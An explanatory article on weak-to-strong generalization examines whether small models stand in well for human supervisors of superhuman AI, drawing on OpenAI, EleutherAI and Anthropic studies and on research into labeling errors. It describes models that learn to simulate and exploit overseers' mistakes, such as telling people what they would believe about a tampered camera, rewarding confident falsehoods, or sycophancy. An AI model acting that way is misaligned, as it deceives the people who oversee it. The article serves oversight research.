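# How well small-model supervisors stand in for humans overseeing superhuman AI

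## The weak-to-strong experiment and what it stands in for

A large AI model trained on the answers of a smaller, less accurate model often becomes more accurate than the smaller one. OpenAI researchers named this effect weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. They wanted to know what happens when humans have to train AI systems whose work they can no longer judge. They could not run that experiment, so they used a small model in place of the human. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the work, reduced the question to "can small models supervise large models?" How well the answer applies to humans depends on how closely a small model resembles a human overseer in the respects that affect the result.

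### Why a stand-in is necessary

Language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then finetune them, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples, and much of this finetuning relies on human judgment. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

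*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Developers could still train the model on human verdicts, but some would be wrong, and it is unclear what the model would learn from them. It might learn the task the reviewers had in mind, or it might become a human simulator, a model that outputs what a human would say rather than what it has reason to believe is true.

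In most domains, researchers cannot directly test how well a superhuman model would do when trained on flawed human labels, because grading it takes correct answers that people cannot supply. Better models do not remove this difficulty. The exceptions include games and formal proofs, where a program can check the answer. Burns and colleagues described earlier research as avoiding the difficulty either by staying with theory and toy problems or by studying people supervising the models of the day, whose outputs people could mostly still evaluate. Another proposal, known as sandwiching, has people who know less than the model oversee it and uses experts or known answers to check the results.

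The weak-to-strong experiment models human oversight of superhuman AI at a lower level of ability. A small model stands in for the human, and a larger one stands in for the superhuman system. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they can measure exactly how much the errors in the small model's labels reduce the larger model's performance. They also need no human participants, which makes each experiment cheap and fast.

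### Three steps and a score

For a given task, with a set of questions and correct answers, the procedure of Burns and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The experimenters finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels new items that it did not see in training, and it gets some of them wrong.
2. They finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. The student never sees the correct ones.
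3. They finetune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the larger model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training data.

In the language tasks, for instance, the team split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. The labels were probabilities, so the student's training data included the supervisor's confidence in each answer, which might be 55% for one and 98% for another. The team then tested all the models on questions with known answers.

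The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student has recovered 15 of them, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

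PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Accuracies of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, but there a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would move the score to 0 or 1. PGR also requires the ceiling, which takes correct labels to measure, so nobody could compute it for humans overseeing a superhuman model. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, concluded that even if a superhuman model does generalize well from human labels, confirming this takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

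The training in step 2 rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and a student that did so perfectly would have a PGR of exactly 0. The student could still score above 0 because the labels may not need to teach it anything new. A model that can write complicated code has presumably already learned most of what it needs to judge whether code follows an instruction. The weak labels would then only need to indicate which of the many things the model can do is the one the trainers want.

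EleutherAI put the same idea in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, since the flawed rules fit the labels more closely. But pretraining gives the student a prior that favors the truth, and when finetuning data is limited, the prior can outweigh that evidence. On this account, the outcome depends on how the supervisor's mistakes appear to the student and on what the student learned in pretraining. A human supervisor could differ from a small model in both respects.

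### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They converted 22 language datasets to yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. On these questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On reward modeling, where the task is to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

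The team also tried adding a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain finetuning when the student was small.

The reward-modeling figure deserves more weight than it usually gets next to the language results, because reward modeling is the task in the study closest to how developers train assistants. In 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concluded from its results that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". Burns, Izmailov and colleagues softened "will likely" to "may" in the peer-reviewed version (2024), although the numbers had not changed.

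EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect that OpenAI found. Using a supervisor with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with eight billion, it found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure. Two papers from 2025 still use the experimental design. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* describes a weak model that simulates human supervision, and in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* a small language model acts as the human who produces the data.

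In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did the research themselves. Two people first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6, working for a combined 800 hours, reached 0.97. The agents' score is probably somewhat inflated, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set a validation set. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study for a wider audience, still relies on the 2023 analogy, in which the weak model "stands in for humans".

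### The differences that the authors named

Burns and colleagues did not claim that the analogy was complete. They called the remaining differences disanalogies and named two.

One difference between the experiment and the future problem is imitation saliency, which is how easily a student can represent and reproduce its supervisor's judgments, including the mistakes. A future model that learns from human text will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say. If it is then trained on human labels, copying human judgments may be the easiest way to fit those labels. GPT-4 had not been trained to a comparable degree to predict a small model's answers, and the team's measurements suggested that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors.

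The other difference is pretraining leakage. People can do the experiment's tasks, such as answering simple science questions, and they write about them, so the student has probably seen human-level answers to similar questions during pretraining. A superhuman model may never have seen a superhuman answer to anything. Any knowledge it has beyond human level would be latent, learned without seeing it stated as an answer, and may be harder to draw out. An image-classification test without any leakage still gave a sizable PGR, but leakage could have affected the main results.

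According to the authors, both differences make weak supervision look more effective in the experiment than it may prove to be with humans supervising superhuman models.

In an appendix on method, Burns and colleagues also proposed a criterion for when an experiment of this kind is good enough. They consider a setup analogous if its results do not rest on assumptions that will later fail. This standard is more useful than general resemblance, because a small model differs from a human in countless ways and most of them are harmless. For example, a small model costs less and does not get bored, but no one has suggested that a positive PGR depends on either. By contrast, if a positive PGR depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy, and human errors turn out to be easy to copy, the result rests on an assumption that will fail. A critic who points out a difference therefore also has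 to explain how it would change the result, and in which direction.

The appendix also applied the criterion to the choice of methods. The team preferred finetuning to prompting, which gives the model instructions or examples without changing the model itself. They argued that prompting tends to produce likely human text, which is no longer helpful when the desired answer is one that no human would write. They also advised researchers to list their assumptions, check how much the results change when an assumption changes, and revise the setup as models change. Their own list included the assumption that base models (pretrained but not yet finetuned) have no long-term goals, and the possible assumption that the gap to bridge is at most about four orders of magnitude in effective computation.

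Burns and colleagues suggested testing the stand-in by replacing the small-model supervisors with people. Their 2023 paper proposed having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results were similar. The 2024 version suggested using people who label items outside their expertise.

### What the stand-in has to predict

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" says only that, in an analogous setup, today's results would be "qualitatively similar" to future ones. That phrase can cover at least three predictions, which need different amounts of evidence. The weakest is that a method that helps when a small model supervises will also help when a human does. A stronger prediction is that the better of two methods with small-model supervisors will also be the better one with humans. The strongest is that the size of the effect will carry over, so a PGR of 0.8 in the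 experiment would mean something near 0.8 in the human case.

A disanalogy can make the predicted size of an effect wrong without changing which method is better. Suppose two methods score 0.4 and 0.8 with a small-model supervisor, and human supervision halves both scores, to 0.2 and 0.4. The predicted sizes were badly wrong, but a researcher who picked the second method picked correctly. The ranking may change when a disanalogy affects the methods unequally. This could happen with the confidence loss, which works largely by making the student copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. If human mistakes are easier to copy, the confidence loss may have more to correct and so help more. Or the student may copy human mistakes so readily that it becomes confident in them, and rewarding confidence would then reinforce them.

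Experiments with models as both supervisor and student give some idea of how far to trust each kind of prediction. Predictions of direction are the most reliable, at least for plain finetuning on weak labels. Burns and colleagues found a positive PGR in nearly every combination of task, supervisor and student. Methods that add something to plain finetuning are less dependable. When Anthropic tested the agents' two best methods for chat preferences on other tasks, the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

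The best technique depends on the task and on the capability gap between the models. In the 2023 experiments, the confidence loss worked best on the language tasks. A chain of intermediate-sized models, each supervising the next, worked best on chess puzzles, and extra training on unlabeled conversations worked best for reward modeling. The confidence loss beat plain finetuning at large gaps and lost to it at some small ones. At the modest gap that EleutherAI tested, it did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the result was not statistically significant. Applying a ranking of techniques to human supervisors therefore requires some estimate of the gap between humans and the future model, which nobody has measured.

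The methods have transferred least well to larger models. With the same two models throughout, the agents' best method scored 0.97 on chat preferences and 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger production model. This method, which estimates which weak labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them, had scored 0.78 on the original chat data. On Sonnet 4 it improved the held-out evaluation by half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspected that they had failed to get a usable signal from the larger model and that the method itself might be sound, since they had tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences.

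None of these comparisons involved a human supervisor. They show how much results vary across tasks and models when the supervisor is a small model, so replacing it with a person adds a further source of error. How much this matters depends on the decision. A reliable ranking is enough for a laboratory choosing which technique to develop next, but to decide whether to rely on a reward model trained by people on tasks beyond their ability, the laboratory needs to know how many errors remain, which a ranking doesn't show.

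## How human labeling errors differ from small-model errors

A student's performance depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and the structure of the supervisor's errors, meaning which items the supervisor gets wrong and how predictable those mistakes are.

Suppose two supervisors each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other is wrong on exactly the longest 20% of questions. Each supervisor labels plenty of data for a student, which learns to predict those labels as well as the questions allow. The strong ceiling is 100%.

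When the mistakes are random, nothing in a question indicates whether its label is wrong. The label is right four times in five, so the best prediction is always the correct answer, and the student scores 100% on new questions. Its PGR is (100 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 1. The other student can learn the pattern in its labels' mistakes, which fall on the longest prompts. It predicts the labels perfectly by answering those prompts incorrectly and the others correctly, so it scores 80% and has a PGR of 0.

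Predictable mistakes don't always do this much damage. Suppose a supervisor never errs on the shorter half of the prompts and errs on a random 40% of the longer half. It is also 80% accurate, and prompt length predicts where it errs. But most of its labels on long prompts are still right, so the correct answer remains the best prediction of its label, and PGR is again 1. On yes-or-no questions, an ideal student inherits mistakes only on groups of items that it can recognize and that the supervisor gets wrong more often than right. Real students have limited data and learn less reliably from a 60–40 majority than from clean labels, so weaker biases can hurt them too.

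### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes in an appendix, using a set of science questions called SciQ. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal features without changing the model. Each supervisor's probe used only some of the features and the student's used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce its supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labeled another 13,000.

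Students trained on these labels barely improved on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which indicates that they had picked up some of the mistakes. The team then replaced the supervisors' mistakes with random ones by flipping correct labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these did much better than the labels they had learned from. In a third experiment, the team added random flips to the labels of one fixed supervisor. The students ended up close to that supervisor's accuracy without the flips, because they had filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

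Human labels probably contain a mix of careless slips and misunderstandings. If so, a student model could score well above its human supervisors without correcting any of the misunderstandings.

Another experiment compared six error patterns at the same error rate, with results for three datasets. One pattern was the usual small-model supervisor's. The team created the other five by flipping the labels of random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the items on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely across patterns.

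The course of training also depended on the type of error. Students trained on a real small model's labels often generalized well at first and later overfitted to the supervisor's errors, though the confidence loss reduced this overfitting. Students overfitted much faster when the errors fell on the longest prompts, and they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. Stopping training early may therefore protect a student from small-model errors but come too late to protect it from human errors, if those are as easy to fit as the errors on the longest prompts.

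Burns and colleagues found that adding random noise to a small model's labels made students copy the supervisor less, especially early in training, but did not improve their final performance. They also pointed out that random errors, which are easy to generalize from, are very unlike the errors people make. None of the six patterns came from human labels, so the experiment cannot establish where human supervisors fall within this range.

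### Whether people and models miss the same items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It takes the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong and corrects for the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

Two supervisors who are each 80% accurate and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. If this actually happens on 84% of items, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items.

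Geirhos and colleagues showed ten people and a range of image-recognition networks 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. κ averaged 0.33 between people, but only 0.07, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. These networks are old, but newer ones still differ from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike ordinary training data, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for later vision models and people.

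Vision-language models show similar differences. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that every model's pattern of errors on six chart-reading tests was much further from the human pattern than sampling noise could explain. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) examined 25 human and 25 model errors and classed nine of the model errors and none of the human errors as "unnatural".

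On text, people and models have more mistakes in common. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' answers with test takers' answers on 3,202 multiple-choice exam questions. When a model with half a billion parameters was wrong, it picked the test takers' most common wrong answer about half the time, compared with a third if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Larger models reached 59%. Even a very small model therefore shares some human misconceptions, or at least picks the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

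A small model may find different questions hard than people do. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well more than 20 models could estimate the difficulty of questions for human learners. The models' estimates converged on one another rather than on the human data, and larger models were not reliably better. Burns and colleagues also observed that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

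When studies ask people and models to mark errors in a text, the two often mark different passages. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in two sets of summaries. On a scale where 1 means identical marks, their agreement was 0.20 on one set and 0.11 on the other. Agreement between one of them and the model Gemma 3 was 0.07 on both sets. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found that people agreed with each other more than with models on most types of translation error, though agreement between people never exceeded 0.51.

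A model can disagree with human annotators and still be right. When reviewers for *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked models' marks by hand, the marks they judged correct overlapped only 24% with those of human annotators. Many of the differences must therefore be real errors that the annotators had missed or marked elsewhere.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each, and gave the same instructions to 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and the three doctoral students who wrote the paper. Recent models agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the doctoral students agreed with each other. Models also disagreed most on the texts that divided people. The crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students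 less than the models did.

One older, weaker model in the study was an exception to this pattern. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) suggests why capability would matter. It separates errors caused by an unclear task, which people also make, from errors caused by the model. On the four tasks tested, a more advanced model made fewer errors of its own, while the share due to the task changed by less than 1%. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors are ones that people also make.

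Weak-to-strong experiments use weak supervisors because they lack ability, so more of their mistakes should be ones people would not make. Findings that recent models annotate like people therefore apply more to the models that would serve as strong students than to the weak supervisors. Nakamura and colleagues also had no correct answers to compare with, so their agreement rates show that people and models disagree over the same texts but can't show that both make the same mistakes.

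### Human mistakes that a student could learn

A difference between human and small-model errors biases the experiment only if a student can learn one set more easily. Human labelers' response to tone looks learnable. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write responses in an assertive or a cautious tone and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary responses, although the researchers estimated that there were fewer.

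Carelessness does not seem to explain why tone swayed the workers. In a companion experiment, they were sometimes shown a response written for a different prompt, and they rated it below the genuine one more than 97% of the time.

A strong language model can easily represent whether a text sounds confident, so raters' bias toward confident-sounding text resembles the long-prompt pattern more than random noise. Experiments with small models will be too optimistic in this respect unless small models have an equally learnable bias. The size of the overestimate depends on how often people are fooled, because an ideal student would inherit the bias only for errors that most raters miss.

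The reward-modeling experiment by Burns and colleagues could not have detected such a bias, because it treated people's preferences as the correct answers. If raters preferred a confident falsehood, the experiment marked a student correct for preferring it too. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of overall quality correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68) and that factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did, which gives reason to expect such cases.

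Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured how much human labeling errors harm a student. They paid workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Three workers labeled each image, and each of the three resulting sets of labels was wrong for 17% to 18% of the images. For comparison, they generated synthetic labels in which the same classes were mixed up equally often, but the errors did not depend on what each image looked like.

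A network trained in the standard way on one of the human-labeled sets reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 91.0% when trained on the matching synthetic labels and 92.9% when trained on correct labels. If label accuracy (82.8%) counts as the supervisor's score, PGR is about 0.2 for the human labels and 0.8 for the synthetic ones. These values are rough because label accuracy was measured on the training images and the network's accuracy on separate test images. The network was also trained from scratch, whereas strong students are pretrained.

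The human labels were harder to learn from because people made their mistakes on particular, misleading images. When Wei and colleagues sorted each class into five clusters of similar images, the clusters had different patterns of confusion. The network could fit those patterns and became highly confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong synthetic ones. In a version with 100 classes, where 40% of the human labels were wrong, the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. Even an ideal student would inherit mistakes like these. On average, though, human labels in that version were only 1.2 points worse than synthetic labels under standard training.

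Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) studied errors closer to a small model's than synthetic noise is. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, they took wrong labels from trained "rater models", much as weak-to-strong experiments later did. They compared these labels with about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of labels have the same distribution on every image. With 13% of labels wrong, the distance from the human labels was 0.180 for the rater models and 0.207 for random errors. With 52% wrong, the distances were 0.742 and 0.787. By this measure, a trained model's errors are only slightly closer to human errors than random errors are. The people made far fewer mistakes than the rater models, so the team scaled up the human errors to match, which may have affected the comparison.

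Gu and colleagues also found that, in tasks with more than two classes, rater-model labels tended to be easier to learn from than labels with random errors at the same rate. Wei and colleagues found that human labels were harder to learn from than synthetic ones on CIFAR-10. Together, these results suggest that experiments with small-model supervisors overestimate how well models learn from human labels in image classification with many classes. This inference is tentative because the two studies used different synthetic labels, and those of Wei and colleagues preserved which classes people confuse. It also may not extend to yes-or-no questions, the format of OpenAI's language experiments. For such questions, Gu and colleagues found model-made labels harder to learn from than labels with random errors, and neither study had human labels for comparison.

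Small-model experiments may also be optimistic because their supervisors label familiar material, drawn from the same dataset as their training questions. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyzed supervisors that had learned a misleading shortcut because some group of examples was rare in their training data. With enough labels, the student still outperformed its supervisor if the group was equally rare in the data to be labeled. The gain shrank with the square of the difference between the group's shares of the two datasets, and could disappear if the difference was large enough. People have learned to judge human work, so judging a superhuman model's output would be a much bigger change of material than any the small-model supervisors faced.

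### Human mistakes that cancel out

People also make mistakes that a student should easily learn to ignore. Geirhos and colleagues mention that participants may make more mistakes toward the end of an experiment because of fatigue, and they recommend shuffling the items for each person. After shuffling, these mistakes are unrelated to an item's content, so they are random noise to the student. A finetuned small model has no comparable source of noise, since it gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same question.

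Models tend to repeat their mistakes even when their answers vary from run to run. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on a path-following task where the answer was a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. People are probably less consistent. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people and language models made similar kinds of mistakes on grid puzzles, but order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models. A student model that receives each item separately cannot learn an error that depends on what the rater saw earlier.

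If human errors contain more of this noise than small-model errors at the same accuracy, the small-model experiments are too pessimistic. Fatigue could also have the opposite effect if tired raters rely more on tone or length, because a student can learn the mistakes that result. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators look for shortcuts and judge by superficial features such as fluency.

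A weak-to-strong experiment typically uses one small model, which applies the same flawed rules to the whole dataset, while human labels usually come from many people with different misconceptions. In the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected, 40% of images received at least one wrong label from the three workers. If the workers' mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 44%, so their mistakes overlapped only a little more than chance. A majority vote cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%. A student trained on many people's labels gets some of this benefit even without a vote, because a misconception that few of them hold is outnumbered in the data.

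This advantage depends on most people being right. Most people can recognize a truck, and those who can't are wrong for different reasons. But if no reviewer can follow a million lines of code, they may all approve the same flaw, and adding reviewers would only make the wrong label more consistent. The case for pessimism is therefore stronger for tasks people can do than for the harder tasks that weak-to-strong research is meant to address.

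### Differences whose effect is unclear

Small-model supervisors also provide more information per label than human raters, who usually just pick an answer without giving a probability. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence were right. Training on these probabilities pushes the student less strongly toward an answer when the supervisor's confidence is low.

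Students of human supervisors might do worse for this reason, but there is little evidence that they do. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class with the highest confidence helped when the supervisor was about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Agreement among several people can also indicate how confident to be in a label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and asked an expert to label a sample independently. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of comments and on 96% of those where the workers had been unanimous. Unanimity is a poor guide, though, when everyone shares a misconception.

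In the same study, the workers agreed with one another only moderately, and they disagreed more about whether a comment was hostile than about whether it concerned immigration. Some of these disagreements may have no correct answer. In those cases PGR is no longer meaningful, because the strong ceiling depends on whose labels count as correct. Using the majority vote as ground truth in a weak-to-strong experiment means counting reasonable minority views as errors.

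Hakimi and colleagues also found that the pattern of errors depended on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.2 labeled 21.8% of the comments anti-immigrant when it answered two questions, one about topic and one about hostility, and 30.2% when it answered a single question. They then trained the same kinds of small classifiers on labels from people and from models. Only the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels had a balance of false positives and false negatives similar to that of classifiers trained on human labels. A result obtained with one small-model supervisor may therefore not hold for another, or even for the same model with a different prompt.

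The effect of the error source on how training methods rank is the hardest to predict. Wei and colleagues tested several techniques for learning from unreliable labels. On one set of synthetic CIFAR-10 labels, standard training scored 91.0% and a technique called Co-teaching+ scored 90.6%. On the corresponding human labels, Co-teaching+ led by 89.7% to 85.0%. DivideMix, the best technique on those human labels, scored less than half a point lower on them than on the synthetic ones. A researcher with only the synthetic labels would have seen no reason to prefer Co-teaching+ to standard training. The study did not include small-model labels, so whether they would mislead researchers in the same way is unknown.

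## How easily a strong model can imitate its supervisor

Any capable student can learn a mistake that depends on prompt length. To predict mistakes that depend on what the supervisor knows, believes or finds plausible, a student needs some model of the supervisor. The worry about imitation saliency is that a student may copy many of a person's mistakes even if it copies few of a small model's.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

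Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated the danger with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A predictor within the system forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. But the footage would look just as good if a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since it can forecast what the camera shows even after the camera stops showing the real room. Christiano and his co-authors therefore imagined adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

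People train the reporter by answering such questions in cases simple enough for them to follow. At least two kinds of reporter would fit their answers. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answer whenever people are right, so training does not favor either. They differ when the footage fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

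The direct translator and the simulator fit error-free labels equally well, but mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 950 right, the direct translator matches 950 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this but mostly set human mistakes aside, because the problem exists even without them. In weak-to-strong experiments the labels always contain mistakes, so a simulator would have this advantage.

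They looked for any case, however unlikely, in which a training strategy fails, so they showed only that good performance on the labels can't rule out a human simulator. How likely training is to produce one depends on how easily the student can learn to simulate its supervisor.

### What pretraining teaches about the supervisor

A language model can better predict the next words of an exam answer, a product review or an argument if it represents what the writer believes, including the writer's mistaken beliefs. A large model may therefore already contain something close to a human simulator before finetuning starts, and human labels would only need to elicit it. But pretraining does not reward a model for predicting which science questions a classifier the size of GPT-2 will get wrong, so a student has to learn that from the weak labels alone.

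To copy a supervisor's mistakes, a large model needs a hypothesis that predicts the supervisor's labels as a whole. Being able to represent everything the supervisor can is not enough. Suppose a supervisor usually judges answers by whether they are correct but judges 10% of them by whether they are long. A student may be able to represent both rules but not when the supervisor switches between them. Correctness then fits the labels better than anything else the student can represent, so it learns correctness.

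A student that could predict when its supervisor switches between kinds of reasoning would fit the labels better, but it would also copy the supervisor's mistakes. A much stronger student might learn this pattern from enough labels, so the switching should protect less against imitation as the capability gap between the models and the amount of data grow. With human supervisors, the student may have already learned the pattern in pretraining, because predicting text by many writers who reason in different ways takes some sense of which kind of reasoning a question will prompt.

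### How much students copy small models

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by the share of test questions on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that agrees with 66 of the supervisor's correct answers and 18 of its 30 wrong ones agrees with it 84% of the time. That student gets 78 questions right, the 66 plus the 12 where it rejected a wrong answer, so it outscores its supervisor even though it copies more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

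In the 2023 experiments, students trained with plain finetuning often agreed with their supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, across all three kinds of task and all model sizes. In a few of the cases where the confidence loss worked best, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisor, even though they had trained only on the supervisor's labels.

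Comparing the student at its best point in training with the student at the end gives an idea of how much imitation hurt its performance. When the team used correct answers to choose the best point, PGR was about 15 percentage points higher on the language tasks and 5 higher on reward modeling. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the reward-modeling task started to fall well before the student had seen all of its training data once. The student therefore can't have been memorizing individual items and must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. The team noted that unlimited training data would, in principle, lead to perfect imitation.

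Larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy those mistakes and Burns and colleagues did not stop training early. The team suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when finetuning data is limited. They cited earlier research on distillation, which trains one model to match another's predictions, where a close match was also surprisingly hard to achieve.

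Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which is the main evidence that imitation is a smaller problem in the experiments than it will be with people. They may have been unable to model the supervisor, or they may simply have known more answers, since rejecting a wrong label on a yes-or-no question means giving the right answer. In the first case, much of their advantage could disappear under a human supervisor whom they can model, but in the second, some of it might remain.

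### When copying is trivial

Another experiment by Burns and colleagues left the students' knowledge intact and made copying as easy as possible. The team added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student only had to repeat the verdict to fit the labels.

| Training method | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, supervisor's verdict in the prompt |
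|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The students came from the same pretrained models and presumably had as much knowledge as before, but almost none of it showed in their answers. Even with the relevant knowledge, then, a student can end up imitating its supervisor when imitation is easy enough. The confidence loss still recovered a meaningful part of the gap on several tasks, but its average advantage over plain finetuning fell from about 0.6 to 0.04.

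The way the confidence loss works suggests why. EleutherAI showed that the simplest form of the loss replaces each weak label with a weighted average of that label and the student's current answer, after rounding the student's answer to yes or no. With equal weights, if the supervisor gives a 30% probability of yes and the student leans toward yes, the new training target is 65%, so the student is trained toward yes even though the label favors no. This helps if the student leans toward yes because of something it knows. If the student is instead repeating a mistake the supervisor made, its answer agrees with the label and the loss reinforces the mistake.

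Human supervision is unlikely to be as extreme as the experiment, because a student usually has to predict a person's verdict and will sometimes get it wrong. But some conversations do contain the verdict, since a user may state an opinion before asking a question. A model that tends to agree with the user's opinion, whatever the facts, is called sycophantic. If raters reward agreement with their own stated views, training offers the model nearly the same shortcut as in the experiment. Sycophancy takes less skill than human simulation, because the model only has to read the person's view. A test for sycophancy measures how readily a model defers to a stated view, so a model could pass and still be very good at predicting unstated ones.

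### What disagreement guarantees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a link between a student's improvement and its failure to imitate. Their result concerns tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the correct one:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Disagreement is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the disagreement is zero, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

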